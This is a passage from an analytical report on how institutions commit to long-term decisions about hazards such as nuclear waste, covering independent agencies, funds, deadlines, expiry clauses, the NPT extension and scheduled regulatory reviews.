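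Survival is also a poor measure of success. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies" that kept operating without making progress on their mandates. Functioning organisations tended to have secretariats that could attract able staff and set policy for themselves, which is some evidence that independence helps a body function as well as survive. But the causation may also run the other way, since able people may prefer to join an organisation that already works.

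In a later policy brief, Gray proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past record. This would detect an organisation that is winding down, but it could miss one that is active but deadlocked, like the Conference on Disarmament.

Terminating an agency is not always a failure. When American agencies close, another agency usually takes over their functions and may do the work better. Boin, Fahy and 't Hart (2020), in *Guardians of Public Value*, argued that the few public organisations that people come to value deeply survive by changing whatever they must to protect their core purpose. Their argument is close to Steinberg's idea of resilience, and the evidence for it has a similar weakness, since all twelve of the book's cases were chosen because they had succeeded.

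### Two ways to save for nuclear waste

The United States and Finland both made nuclear electricity pay for its own waste, but they gave control of the money to different people.

American utilities paid a tenth of a cent into the Nuclear Waste Fund for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and passed the cost on to their customers. Collection ended in 2014, after a federal court ruled that the government could not keep charging for a programme it had stopped. The fund still earns interest and holds about $50 billion. The programme was supposed to finance itself, but Bowen (2021) explains in *Forging a Path Forward on US Nuclear Waste Management* that budget laws of the 1980s and 1990s cut it off from much of the money. The fees counted as federal income, while spending on the repository had to compete with other programmes under annual limits, so Congress gained nothing in its budget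 by spending the fees as intended.

Finland's State Nuclear Waste Management Fund works more like a deposit. Each year the government estimates the cost of dealing with all existing waste, including dismantling the reactors, and each nuclear company must have enough in the fund to cover its share. The companies pay for the work themselves, through Posiva. As they complete it, the estimate of the remaining cost falls and the fund returns the surplus. If a company failed, the state could use the deposit to finish the work.

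| | United States | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Utilities and their customers, until 2014 | Nuclear companies, which recover the cost through electricity prices |
| Who can spend the money | The Department of Energy, when Congress votes to release it | The companies, which get money back as they complete the work; the state, if a company fails |
| What remains | About $50 billion | Roughly €3 billion |
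| What delay does | Interest builds up, and taxpayers compensate the utilities | The companies' money stays in the fund |

The Finnish companies have been able to borrow back much of their deposit against collateral, which reduces the pressure on them. Even so, a Finnish company that delays the work also delays the return of its own money, while an American utility can collect damages for as long as the government fails to act. Finland's parliament would also have to change the law to stop the work, rather than just leave it out of a budget.

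The American balance is less useful than it looks, because the fund holds government bonds and the Treasury has already spent the cash it received for them. For any withdrawal, the government would have to borrow more, raise taxes or cut other spending, which gives members of Congress with no interest in Nevada a reason to leave the fund alone.

### A separate waste organisation for the United States

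According to Bowen, reports since the 1970s have argued for moving nuclear waste from the Department of Energy, which has many other missions, to an organisation with no other job. The Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which the Obama administration set up after it halted Yucca Mountain, made the best-known version of this case in 2012. It proposed a federal corporation that would have direct access to the waste fund and look for sites by consent, under a board nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Later administrations gave consent-based siting varying support (Rampal, 2026). Senators introduced several bills to create a new waste organisation, but Congress passed none.

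The newest plan comes from people who were on opposite sides over Yucca Mountain. Lake Barrett, a Republican engineer, ran the Department of Energy's waste office and led the scientific evaluation of the site. Allison Macfarlane, a Democrat and a geologist, spent decades criticising the site, sat on the Blue Ribbon Commission and later chaired the NRC. In January 2026 they and nine co-authors published *The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S.* (Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an organisation called NuCorp.

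Reactor owners would set up NuCorp under a new federal law. Barber (2026) reported in *Panel of experts seek new entity to handle nuclear waste* that it could be a public benefit or non-profit corporation with a board of directors. Barrett and Macfarlane (2026) described the rest of the design in *Opposites can solve nuclear waste problems working together*. NuCorp would transport, store and dispose of commercial spent fuel, and could take the government's own waste under contract. It would receive the interest on the waste fund, and the principal would move to an escrow account until needed. An independent advisory committee would report to Congress and the public, and the NRC would license every facility. NuCorp could build a central store of limited size, but any store or repository would need a voluntary agreement with the state and the local or tribal government.

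At 3% or 4% interest, $50 billion earns $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year, more than Congress ever gave Yucca Mountain in a single year. NuCorp would also escape the two-, four- and six-year election cycles that Barrett and Macfarlane blame for the department's failure.

Supporters of utility-run waste organisations point out that the model has succeeded in other countries. Utilities in Finland, Sweden and Canada do all own or run a dedicated waste organisation. But so do utilities in Japan, where the organisation has spent more than twenty years looking for a site, and in Switzerland, where one failed twice to secure a site in Nidwalden. A single mission and a separate budget seem to help a programme that has a willing host, but they do not help it find one.

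Published criticism of the plan is still limited. Hoffman (2026), in *NuCorp*, a post on an anti-nuclear activist's blog, called it propaganda and said that no safe solution to nuclear waste exists or ever will. That objection applies to every repository, not specifically to this organisation. A more specific worry is that reactor owners want the fuel off their sites soon, and a central store would achieve that decades before a repository could. Once the store opened, NuCorp's owners would have less reason to press for a repository, which is the harder project. The size limit on the store would help only if later politicians did not raise it. People who distrust the department may also have no more trust in the nuclear industry.

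The plan also needs Congress to give up its yearly control of the money. The second Trump administration has instead kept the search inside the Department of Energy and made reprocessing a priority.

### Who can dismiss the regulator?

NuCorp would still need licences from the NRC, whose own independence has weakened. The NRC's five commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner with about four years left in his term, without citing any of these grounds.

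Hanson's dismissal was one of dozens from independent commissions, and another reached the Supreme Court. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

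The Court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission, but it described executive power broadly, to include issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases about them and suing them. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of other commissions at will. The NRC is very likely one of those commissions, because it writes binding safety rules and decides licensing cases. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve.

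In a separate ruling that day, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because of the central bank's distinct history. The three dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should be exempt. A commission that guards against a hazard lasting 100,000 years has at least as good a practical claim to independence as one that sets interest rates, but the majority's test is based on history.

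A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can end a deadlock. If this ruling had applied when the NRC's commissioners split two to two over Yucca Mountain, President Obama could have broken the tie by dismissing one of the two who opposed him. The next president could then have done the same in the other direction. Residents near a proposed repository would have to judge whether a safety finding reflected the evidence or the commissioners' wish to keep their jobs.

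Congress can respond, but mostly with rules that would slow commissions down. It could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warned that such rules might keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They would replace members' protection with extra vetoes, and a president who wanted a commission to do nothing could leave its seats empty.

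The ruling also affects the choice between the two American waste plans. The Blue Ribbon Commission wanted a board of presidential appointees, whom a president might now be able to dismiss if the corporation held executive power. NuCorp's directors would be chosen by the reactor owners, which probably makes them harder for a president to remove, unless Congress gives the company powers that courts regard as governmental.

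### Two guardians of future generations

Israel and Hungary each created an office to represent future generations, and each later abolished or reduced it.

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up an internal Commission for Future Generations, headed by Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from government bodies and give opinions on bills in a dozen policy areas, though not on defence or foreign affairs. He had no vote or veto, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion. Legislators are often in a hurry, so the threat of delay gave him some influence over what they wrote. Some members complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, though the law still provided for the commission, and in 2010 it abolished the office.

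Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007, after a long campaign by environmental groups, and chose Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, for the post in 2008. He could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, join court cases and comment on bills. Electing him required the votes of two-thirds of parliament, a rule meant to ensure support from more than one party. In 2010 a single party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats and wrote a new constitution, which merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office from 2012. A deputy in that office now looks after future generations, and can study problems and make proposals but generally has to act through the chief ombudsman.

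The Hungarian reform had an ordinary justification, since one office is simpler and cheaper than four. Unlike Israel, Hungary also kept part of the function. Yet the separate post had almost everything that supporters of such bodies ask for, including a broad mandate, real investigative powers, a high threshold for appointment and the backing of citizens' groups, and this could not protect it from a party with enough votes to rewrite the constitution. Israel's commission was easier to remove because the Knesset only had to do nothing when the term ended.

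### The Climate Change Committee and the Delta Commissioner

Britain's Climate Change Committee and the Netherlands' Delta Commissioner have lasted longer, although neither can make the government do anything.

The Climate Change Act of 2008, which passed with almost no opposition, created the UK's Climate Change Committee. Ministers appoint its members, who are experts. The committee recommends "carbon budgets", five-year legal limits on the country's emissions, which the government must set about twelve years ahead. If ministers choose a different limit, they must publish their reasons, and Parliament must approve the figure. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply.

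Ministers set the first six budgets at the levels the committee advised. The country met the first three, which ran to 2022, with some help from the financial crisis and the pandemic. The committee has often reported that policies for meeting later budgets fall short. It cannot take the government to court, but environmental groups can, and in 2022 and 2024 they won rulings that the government's climate plans did not meet the Act's requirements.

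The committee's weak points are appointments and the law itself. Its permanent chair stepped down in mid-2023, and governments took about two years to fill the post, with an interim chair serving in the meantime. In October 2025 the Conservatives, whose governments had adopted three of the six budgets, promised to repeal the Act. Reform UK also wants to abandon the net zero emissions target that the budgets serve. Parliament could repeal the Act by an ordinary majority. Lewis argued more generally that such structures are a weaker commitment in parliamentary systems, where a new majority can change the law more easily than in the United States.

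The Delta Commissioner coordinates Dutch protection against floods and freshwater shortages. The Delta Act, in force since 2012, created the post, and the government appoints the commissioner for up to seven years at a time. Each year the commissioner proposes a programme of works to the minister, who presents it to parliament with the budget. The act also set up the Delta Fund, which provides more than €1 billion a year and has its spending planned well over a decade ahead.

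The commissioner is formally less independent than the British committee, since the post is close to a minister, who can change the proposal. Even so, the commissioner has a good record. The programme led to new safety standards for dykes, which became law in 2017 and are meant to limit everyone's yearly risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 by 2050. Reinforcing the dykes has been slower and more expensive than planned, so the country may miss that date. Dutch politicians argue about the money and about building homes on low ground, but no large party has campaigned to abolish the commissioner.

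Much of the difference comes from the hazards. The flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, and a large part of the Netherlands lies below sea level, so Dutch voters protect themselves when they pay for dykes. British emission cuts mostly benefit people elsewhere or later, and only if other countries act too, while the costs show up in heating and transport. The committee had cross-party support for most of its life and then lost part of it, though its legal powers never changed. Its independence helped it give frank advice, but the survival of the Act depends on whether enough voters and politicians still share the goal.

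The Delta Fund probably matters as well. Regional water authorities and contractors plan around spending they can see years in advance, which gives them a reason to defend it. The British committee funds no public works, and its most reliable allies are people who already agree with it.

### The democratic objection

Voters cannot remove independent experts, and decisions about long-lived hazards are not purely technical. An engineer has no special authority to decide how much risk a village should bear for the rest of the country, or how much people today should pay to protect people in 3000. Protecting such choices from elections may also protect the interests of whoever held power when the body was set up. The ruling in *Slaughter* rests on constitutional text and history, but it fits this objection because it makes officials who regulate the public answer to an elected president.

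Independence can also scatter responsibility. Lewis writes that Harry Truman, as a senator in 1938, wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because transport should be "no political football". By the time he was president in the 1940s, independent bodies had multiplied and nobody could make them work together. Truman complained that transport policy was fragmented and incoherent, and wanted a single department that he could direct.

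The usual reply is that elected politicians should set the goals and leave the means to experts. For instance, the British Parliament votes on each carbon budget after hearing the committee's advice. This answers much of the objection and gives politicians a reason to defend the result, because they voted for it.

Independence works less well when choosing the means also involves choosing the goal. The American rule that a repository must protect people for 10,000 years looked like a technical standard until a court struck it down, but choosing between 10,000 years and a million also meant choosing which generations to protect. Elected politicians cannot settle the goal permanently either, because voters who were children at the time, or not yet born, have as good a claim to change it.

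Finland separated the political decision from the safety decision more clearly than most countries. Parliament decided whether the country wanted the nuclear waste repository, and STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, later judged whether it was safe. STUK could therefore withhold its approval without reopening the political question. Ministers could wait for that approval because nearly every member of Parliament had supported the project.

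## Do fixed terms and deadlines force decisions?

Where politicians agree less than they did in Finland, they often respond to delay by writing a date into the law. Laws on long-lived hazards contain four kinds of date, and each gives people a different reason to act.

| Kind of date | What happens on the day | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for an official | The official leaves or needs reappointment | Officials can make unpopular decisions until then, while opponents can wait for the seat to fall empty |
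| Fixed life for a body | The body closes | Members hurry to finish and gain nothing by prolonging the work, but experienced staff leave |
| Deadline for a decision | Somebody must decide or report | The person responsible acts, if missing the date would cost them something |
| Expiry clause | A rule or body ends unless politicians renew it | Supporters have to win a new vote, and opponents can ask for something in return |

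World Trade Organization appeals judges had fixed terms, so one government could empty their court by blocking new appointments as those terms ended. The American base-closure commissions also existed for fixed periods, and they finished each round's list on time. An ordinary deadline doesn't change what happens if no one decides, so it works only when missing it brings embarrassment, financial consequences or court action. An expiry clause does change what happens, which makes it stronger but riskier.

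### France's fifteen-year appointment

In the late 1980s French officials began exploring possible repository sites without consulting the people who lived there. Protests led Prime Minister Michel Rocard to stop the work and hand the question to Parliament, according to a speech by Bataille and Birraux, the two deputies who handled the subject in Parliament. A law passed on 30 December 1991 was based on Christian Bataille's report for Parliament's science office.

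*Loi no 91-1381 du 30 décembre 1991* (Journal officiel, 1991) committed the government to research on three options: a deep repository, long-term storage at the surface, and transmutation, which means separating out the longest-lived radioactive elements and turning them into shorter-lived ones. A twelve-member commission would evaluate progress every year. Parliament chose six members, including at least two international experts, and the government appointed the other six, mostly from names put forward by the Academy of Sciences. Within fifteen years, the government had to send Parliament an overall assessment and a bill that would authorise a repository if the research supported one.

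Until then, nobody could store waste in the underground research laboratories. That made a laboratory easier for a district to accept, although accepting one also made the district the most likely storage site.

The government met its fifteen-year deadline. In 2005 Andra, the national waste agency, reported that a repository was feasible in the clay it had studied near Bure, in eastern France. The evaluation commission and the safety authority reviewed this work and the country held a public debate, according to a summary in the proceedings of the Assemblée nationale (2016). Deputies passed the bill at its first reading on 12 April 2006, according to a written government answer to the Assemblée nationale, and it became law on 28 June, six months before the deadline.

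The government could complete the task by itself, since it had to produce only a report and a bill. People had also been preparing for the date throughout. Bataille and Birraux counted 23 studies on nuclear waste and safety by Parliament's science office between 1990 and 2005. Bataille, who had taken on the subject in 1989, was still working on it when the bill arrived.

But the three options were not equally ready. The government had promised to study granite as well as clay, but never built a laboratory in granite. Amblard and Salmon (2026), in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a report for the same parliamentary office, called this an unkept promise of the 1990s. Transmutation was still experimental. Many participants in the public debate had shown interest in long-term storage, but Parliament chose the repository, which had a laboratory, a site and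 a feasibility report. A deadline favours the option with the most preparation, so whoever allocates the early research money has a large influence on the final decision.

### The dates France missed

The 2006 law made deep disposal France's reference solution, provided that it stayed reversible for at least a hundred years. Under the new dates in the text published by ASN, then the nuclear safety authority, officials would examine Andra's application in 2015, a prototype transmutation plant would start work by the end of 2020, and the repository would open in 2025. France missed all three dates, and in 2019 it shelved the reactor project on which the transmutation work largely depended.

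The law left open whether "reversible" meant that workers must be able to bring the waste back up, or only that later generations must be able to change the plan. Parliament had to settle this in another law before the government could authorise the repository, but that law had no deadline. Raison (2016), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de l'aménagement du territoire*, reported that the government put the provisions into drafts of two larger bills but removed them before the bills reached Parliament, and that the Senate then added them to a bill on the economy, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because they were unrelated to the bill. A separate law passed in July 2016, a year after officials should have been examining the application.

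That law defined reversibility mainly as the ability of later generations to continue or reconsider the project, with regular reviews. It also adopted an idea from a 2013 public debate, that the repository should begin with a pilot phase in which workers can easily retrieve the packages.

France met the project's 2006 deadline but missed those for 2015 and 2025. The 2006 deadline required ministers to send documents to Parliament. The later ones required Andra to complete a safety case for a first-of-its-kind facility and politicians to pass a law that they had little reason to hurry. Missing them also had few short-term consequences, because the waste could stay in surface stores, mostly at La Hague in Normandy.

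### Cigéo in 2026

Andra applied for permission to create the Cigéo repository on 16 January 2023, according to ASNR, the regulator that replaced ASN. The regulator gave a favourable opinion in late 2025. A public inquiry from 18 May to 16 July 2026 drew 3,166 contributions, 1,528 in favour and 1,548 against, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. In September, the inquiry's commissioners supported the project with two reservations, that Parliament should receive a review of reversibility every five years and that the pilot phase should stop at 6,000 packages. The inquiry was a compulsory step, as Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) noted, but the government must still issue the decree authorising construction.

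The inquiry's timing shows how a date with real consequences can distort a process. Residents had been told to expect the inquiry in the autumn of 2026, but the government brought it forward to May without consulting them. A national committee on nuclear transparency formally regretted the change. The authorities extended the inquiry from 45 days to two months only just before it opened. Amblard and Salmon attributed the earlier date to a wish to avoid further delays to a project that had already had many. Opponents feared that ministers wanted to issue the decree before the 2027 presidential election, according to Boursorama's *Déchets radioactifs*. They had asked a court to postpone the inquiry, but it refused. If the opponents are right, the government hurried because a new president might reopen the decision, whereas the dates in the 2006 law had failed to make it act.

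Amblard and Salmon expect the first radioactive packages around 2050, 25 years later than planned in the 2006 law, and the high-level waste from 2080. (Amblard is on leave from Framatome, a company that builds reactors.) Parliament must vote twice more, around 2060 on a law required for the repository to move beyond the pilot phase, and around 2150 on closing it for good.

### Targets in Germany and the Netherlands

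Under Germany's 2017 law on its restarted search for a nuclear waste repository, the aim was to settle on a site by 2031. In 2022 the federal waste company said this would take until at least 2046 and perhaps 2068. Dekker and van Est concluded that the original date had been too ambitious. Because the date was only an aim and the law attached no consequence to missing it, officials could give it up without a new vote, and nobody lost a job, a licence or any money.

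Germany also licenses its dry stores of spent fuel for terms of 40 years, and the first licence runs out in 2034. These dates look much firmer, but the government cannot let storage end while there is nowhere else to put the fuel. Residents may be able to use a renewal to get thicker walls or better monitoring, but not to get the fuel removed.

An expiry date of this kind has already failed in France. A 1991 law allowed deep stores for dangerous waste only under time-limited permits and required the operator to remove the waste when the permit expired. StocaMine, a store for toxic but non-nuclear waste in an old potash mine in Alsace, opened in 1999 under a 30-year permit. A fire stopped deliveries in 2002. By then, as Amblard and Salmon recount, records of where the waste lay were unreliable, the containers were deteriorating and the tunnels were slowly closing in. The state later removed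 some of the waste and decided to seal in the remaining 42,000 tonnes or so. The promise of removal had helped make the store acceptable, but it failed because nobody had kept removal feasible.

The Dutch had sensible reasons for planning to choose a repository site only around 2100. The country has little waste, its storage buildings should last at least a century, and the repository fund can grow until then. But a date that distant creates little urgency, because nobody in office today will have to answer for the result. France's fifteen-year period gave time for serious research while still allowing one deputy to see the work through.

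A penalty cannot make up for the lack of a workable alternative. The American government has paid utilities billions of dollars because the Department of Energy missed its 1998 deadline to start taking their spent nuclear fuel, but the money comes from taxpayers and the department had nowhere else to take the fuel.

### The treaty that became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bars its other members from having them. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The early American and Soviet drafts set no end date. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up a weapon forever in exchange for a promise they could not enforce, and the negotiators settled on a term of 25 years.

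Governments often limit a treaty's life because they are unsure how its benefits will turn out. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) examined a random sample of 149 international agreements and found that governments were more likely to set an end date when this uncertainty was greater.

Members of the NPT had to meet in 1995 and decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty gave them no option to end it immediately and had no provision for what would happen if they failed to decide.

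Rauf and Johnson (1995) reported that about 80 countries supported indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the opening debate and 10 opposed it. Support soon passed 90, a majority of the 179 members, so supporters of extension could have won a vote. They negotiated instead because a divided result would have left a large minority with little commitment to the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, South Africa proposed a statement of principles and a stronger review process, which became the core of a compromise. On 11 May the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote.

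The members without nuclear weapons got three things in return:

- a set of principles that included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and talks on a ban on producing fissile material
- more preparation for the review conferences held every five years, which would now look forward as well as back
- a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

As many as a third of the members might have refused indefinite extension without these additions, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But the additions were only political commitments, while the extension was legally binding. The test ban is still not in force, the fissile material talks never got going, and the Middle East has no such zone.

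*Looking Back*, a later assessment by the Arms Control Association, reports that many non-nuclear states feel they gave up their "leverage" over disarmament. *A subtle call to greatness* goes further, arguing that the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the members. That claim is consistent with Rauf and Johnson's count only if many governments that accepted permanence would have preferred something else. This is plausible, since governments had reason to avoid opposing the United States in public.

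The non-nuclear states lost some leverage when they gave up an expiry date, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. To use an expiry date, they would have had to threaten to let the treaty end, and most of them needed it to restrain their own neighbours. A series of 25-year extensions would have given them a regular occasion to bargain, but with only that weak threat behind them. Without an expiry date, a nuclear power risks some embarrassment at a review conference but not the loss of the treaty. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement, and the treaty stayed in force each time. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each failure to a dispute over a single region, most recently Iran.

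A treaty with a fixed term can lapse if its members cannot agree on what should follow it, as happened with New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. They failed to agree on a successor and let the treaty expire in February 2026. The NPT would probably have survived a shorter extension in 1995, when relations between the major powers were unusually good, but its members could not count on such good relations in 2020 or 2045.

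### Evidence on expiry clauses

The largest trial of fixed terms has been in American states. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that gave many public bodies an end date and made the legislature review each one before renewing it. Thirty-five more states adopted similar "sunset" laws within about five years. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the laws, counted roughly 1,500 early reviews and found that legislatures had closed about one body in five, many of them small or inactive boards. Reviews took a lot of time and saved little money, and by the time Kearney (1990) surveyed the states in *Sunset*, about a third of them had repealed or suspended their laws. Texas has kept its system since 1977. It has abolished about 40 agencies and merged around 50 others, and it changes many of those it renews.

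Expiry clauses may do more to help a law pass than to end it. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills in the 2007–2008 US Congress and estimated that adding an expiry clause made a bill more likely to pass, even after a statistical correction for sponsors choosing which bills get one. Opponents can accept a temporary defeat more easily than a permanent one. The result comes from a single Congress and depends on that correction, which is hard to check, but it suggests that an end date can help break a deadlock over a first decision.

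Legislators also ignore expiry dates that have no practical effect. Congress authorises many American programmes for a set number of years but funds them separately, and it can keep funding them after the authorisation has ended. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Congress had provided about $516 billion for 2024 to activities whose authorisations had expired. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations seldom end by expiring either.

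None of this evidence shows how a permanent version of the same law would have fared. Politicians tend to put end dates on contested or experimental measures, which would probably have been unstable anyway.

### Attention or hostage-taking?

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accident liability, is the best nuclear example in favour of expiry dates. Congress passed it in 1957 with a ten-year limit on new coverage. At the 1975 renewal, Congress began to shift the cost of a serious accident from the government to a pool funded by reactor owners, and in 1988 it greatly increased what each owner would have to pay. Critics still consider the Act a subsidy, but the end dates gave them repeated chances to get better terms. The Act's lapse in 2002 had little effect because existing reactors kept their coverage and nobody was building new ones. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to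 the end of 2065, so the next such chance is four decades away.

American security rules for chemical plants, by contrast, expired because Congress missed the deadline to renew them. Since 2007 they had required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect their chemicals from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew them, but one senator objected to passing the bill by the Senate's fast procedure, and the programme ended that month. Inspectors could no longer enforce the security plans, and Congress had still not restored the programme two years later.

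An expiry date also lets politicians demand something unrelated in return for renewal. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held back the renewal to force a special session, mainly to pass a law on which toilets transgender people could use. He got the session and the legislature renewed the board, but the toilet bill failed.

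As in the earlier 0–100 example, whoever minds the default least has the bargaining power. The more an expiry would harm most people, the more those who mind it least can demand in return for preventing it.

Routine renewal is the opposite failure, and it is common where almost everyone wants a measure to continue. Congress extended the tax credit for research more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies lobbied for it each time, and sometimes it lapsed for months before Congress restored it retroactively. There is less evidence on whether expiry dates drive away experts, but it seems likely for a small safety body, since an engineer who could work elsewhere has little reason to join an organisation that may close in two years.

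### When a date works

A deadline is most likely to produce a decision when the person responsible can meet it without waiting for others, as French ministers could in 2006. It should fall before the people who set it retire, and someone independent has to check progress so that the evidence is ready in time. Even then, the decision may not be a good one if only one option is ready.

The consequence of missing a deadline matters even more. It has to be practical to impose and uncomfortable for those who are able to act. American taxpayers pay for the missed 1998 deadline, whereas Sweden's 1977 law kept new reactors idle until their owners produced a plan.

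For hazardous technology, it is usually safer to put an end date on the permission to create the hazard than on the body or rules that control it. When a permission lapses, the activity stops and its supporters have to make their case again, whereas a lapsed safeguard leaves the hazard in place without that protection, as happened with the American chemical plants. Someone can still block a permission's renewal to extract concessions, but the loss is more likely to fall on whoever profits from the activity.

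Cigéo's pilot phase follows this principle. If Parliament does not pass a new law around 2060, the repository cannot go beyond the pilot, but the regulator keeps its powers and the packages already underground should remain retrievable. StocaMine also came with a promise of removal, so retrieval at Cigéo will be a real option only if Andra keeps the records in good order, the packages sound and the tunnels open until the vote.

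## Do scheduled reviews correct decisions or postpone them?

The French Parliament's vote on Cigéo around 2060 will be a scheduled review, a reassessment at a time fixed in advance. Such reviews let a government commit to a project without binding later governments to its mistakes. They also give opponents a date to reopen the argument, and give officials who would rather not decide a legitimate-looking reason to wait.

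The result depends largely on six parts of a review:

- the trigger, such as a date or an accident
- the reviewer
- the evidence available
- the question the reviewer has to answer
- the power to change the policy afterwards, which may belong to somebody else
- the default if people disagree about the answer.

U.S. air pollution limits show how these parts work together and are one of the clearest cases of new evidence changing a decision.

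### How evidence changed an air pollution limit

Under a 1977 law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise what researchers know about a pollutant's effects on health, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit to the agency's head, who decides. If nobody acts, the old limit stays in force. The review covers whether that limit still protects health, but doesn't reopen the choice to limit pollution at all.

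The early limits on particulate matter (dust, soot and droplets in the air) targeted visible smoke. Later studies linked illness most strongly to the smaller particles, so the US Environmental Protection Agency switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across and then added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, questioned whether these changes would have happened as readily without scheduled reviews. Congress had funded ten years of research aimed at the coming reviews, with guidance from the National Academy of Sciences. People have little reason to fund studies that might show a decision was wrong if they all regard it as final.

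The timetable worked less well. The EPA often missed the five-year interval and began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. The review requirement worked because people outside the agency could enforce it.

Later disputes exposed a weakness in the choice of reviewer, because the EPA's position shifted with each change of government while the evidence changed much less. In 2018 the agency disbanded the expert panel helping to review particulates. Members of the panel met anyway and advised a lower annual limit for the finest particles, but in 2020 the EPA kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The next administration replaced the outside committee, reopened the review and cut the limit to 9 in 2024. In November 2025, with Donald Trump president again, the agency asked a court to strike that limit down.

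### Why working reviews are rare

McCray and colleagues compiled 32 US federal initiatives for revisiting existing rules, mostly on the environment, health and safety. They counted an initiative as "planned adaptation" only if it included both a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Five qualified: air pollution limits, the aviation safety system, monitoring of medicines after approval, nutritional standards for people, and nutritional standards for animals.

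The researchers excluded more than half of the 32 because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In a few other cases, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

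Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid reviews. A rule is harder to enforce if companies expect it to soften, officials who change their minds can look weak, and re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones. It is more surprising that outsiders don't demand reviews, since companies and campaigners often sue over new rules. McCray and colleagues speculated that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that upsets their plans, and that campaigners fear having to fight richer opponents repeatedly. Where working reviews did exist, somebody outside the agency had imposed them.

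All five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and Congress made it independent of the department that regulates aviation after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners. The board can only recommend changes, but it has made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. Accidents trigger most of its work, so it doesn't have to wait for a scheduled review.

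The survey was informal, and McCray and colleagues expected a wider search to find more examples. It also tested whether programmes had the right parts, which is easier than showing that they produced better rules. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a 2016 conference, took the idea into newer fields, including driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Oye's *Lessons of the Past* (2016), from the same conference, described "adaptive licensing", in which a regulator approves a medicine early for a limited group of patients, monitors them closely and adjusts the licence as evidence arrives.

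A decision can stand for years after a review finds against it. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration gave early approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the company contested the drug's withdrawal and the approval lasted until April 2023. The drug stayed on sale by default during the dispute, so the company benefited from every month of delay.

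### Reviews that somebody is waiting for

Dekker and van Est found that Finland and Sweden tie the steps of their nuclear waste programmes mainly to licences. Someone therefore usually needs a review's result before starting the next piece of work.

Swedish law requires reactor owners to submit a research programme on nuclear waste every three years. Their waste company, SKB, prepares it, and the radiation safety authority reviews it after collecting comments from universities, municipalities and environmental groups. The government then decides whether the programme is adequate and can attach conditions. In January 2000 it told SKB to explain its choice of sites and the alternatives to its copper canisters more fully before drilling began. SKB supplied the material that December, and in November 2001, less than two years after the request, the government accepted it as a basis for investigating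 the sites.

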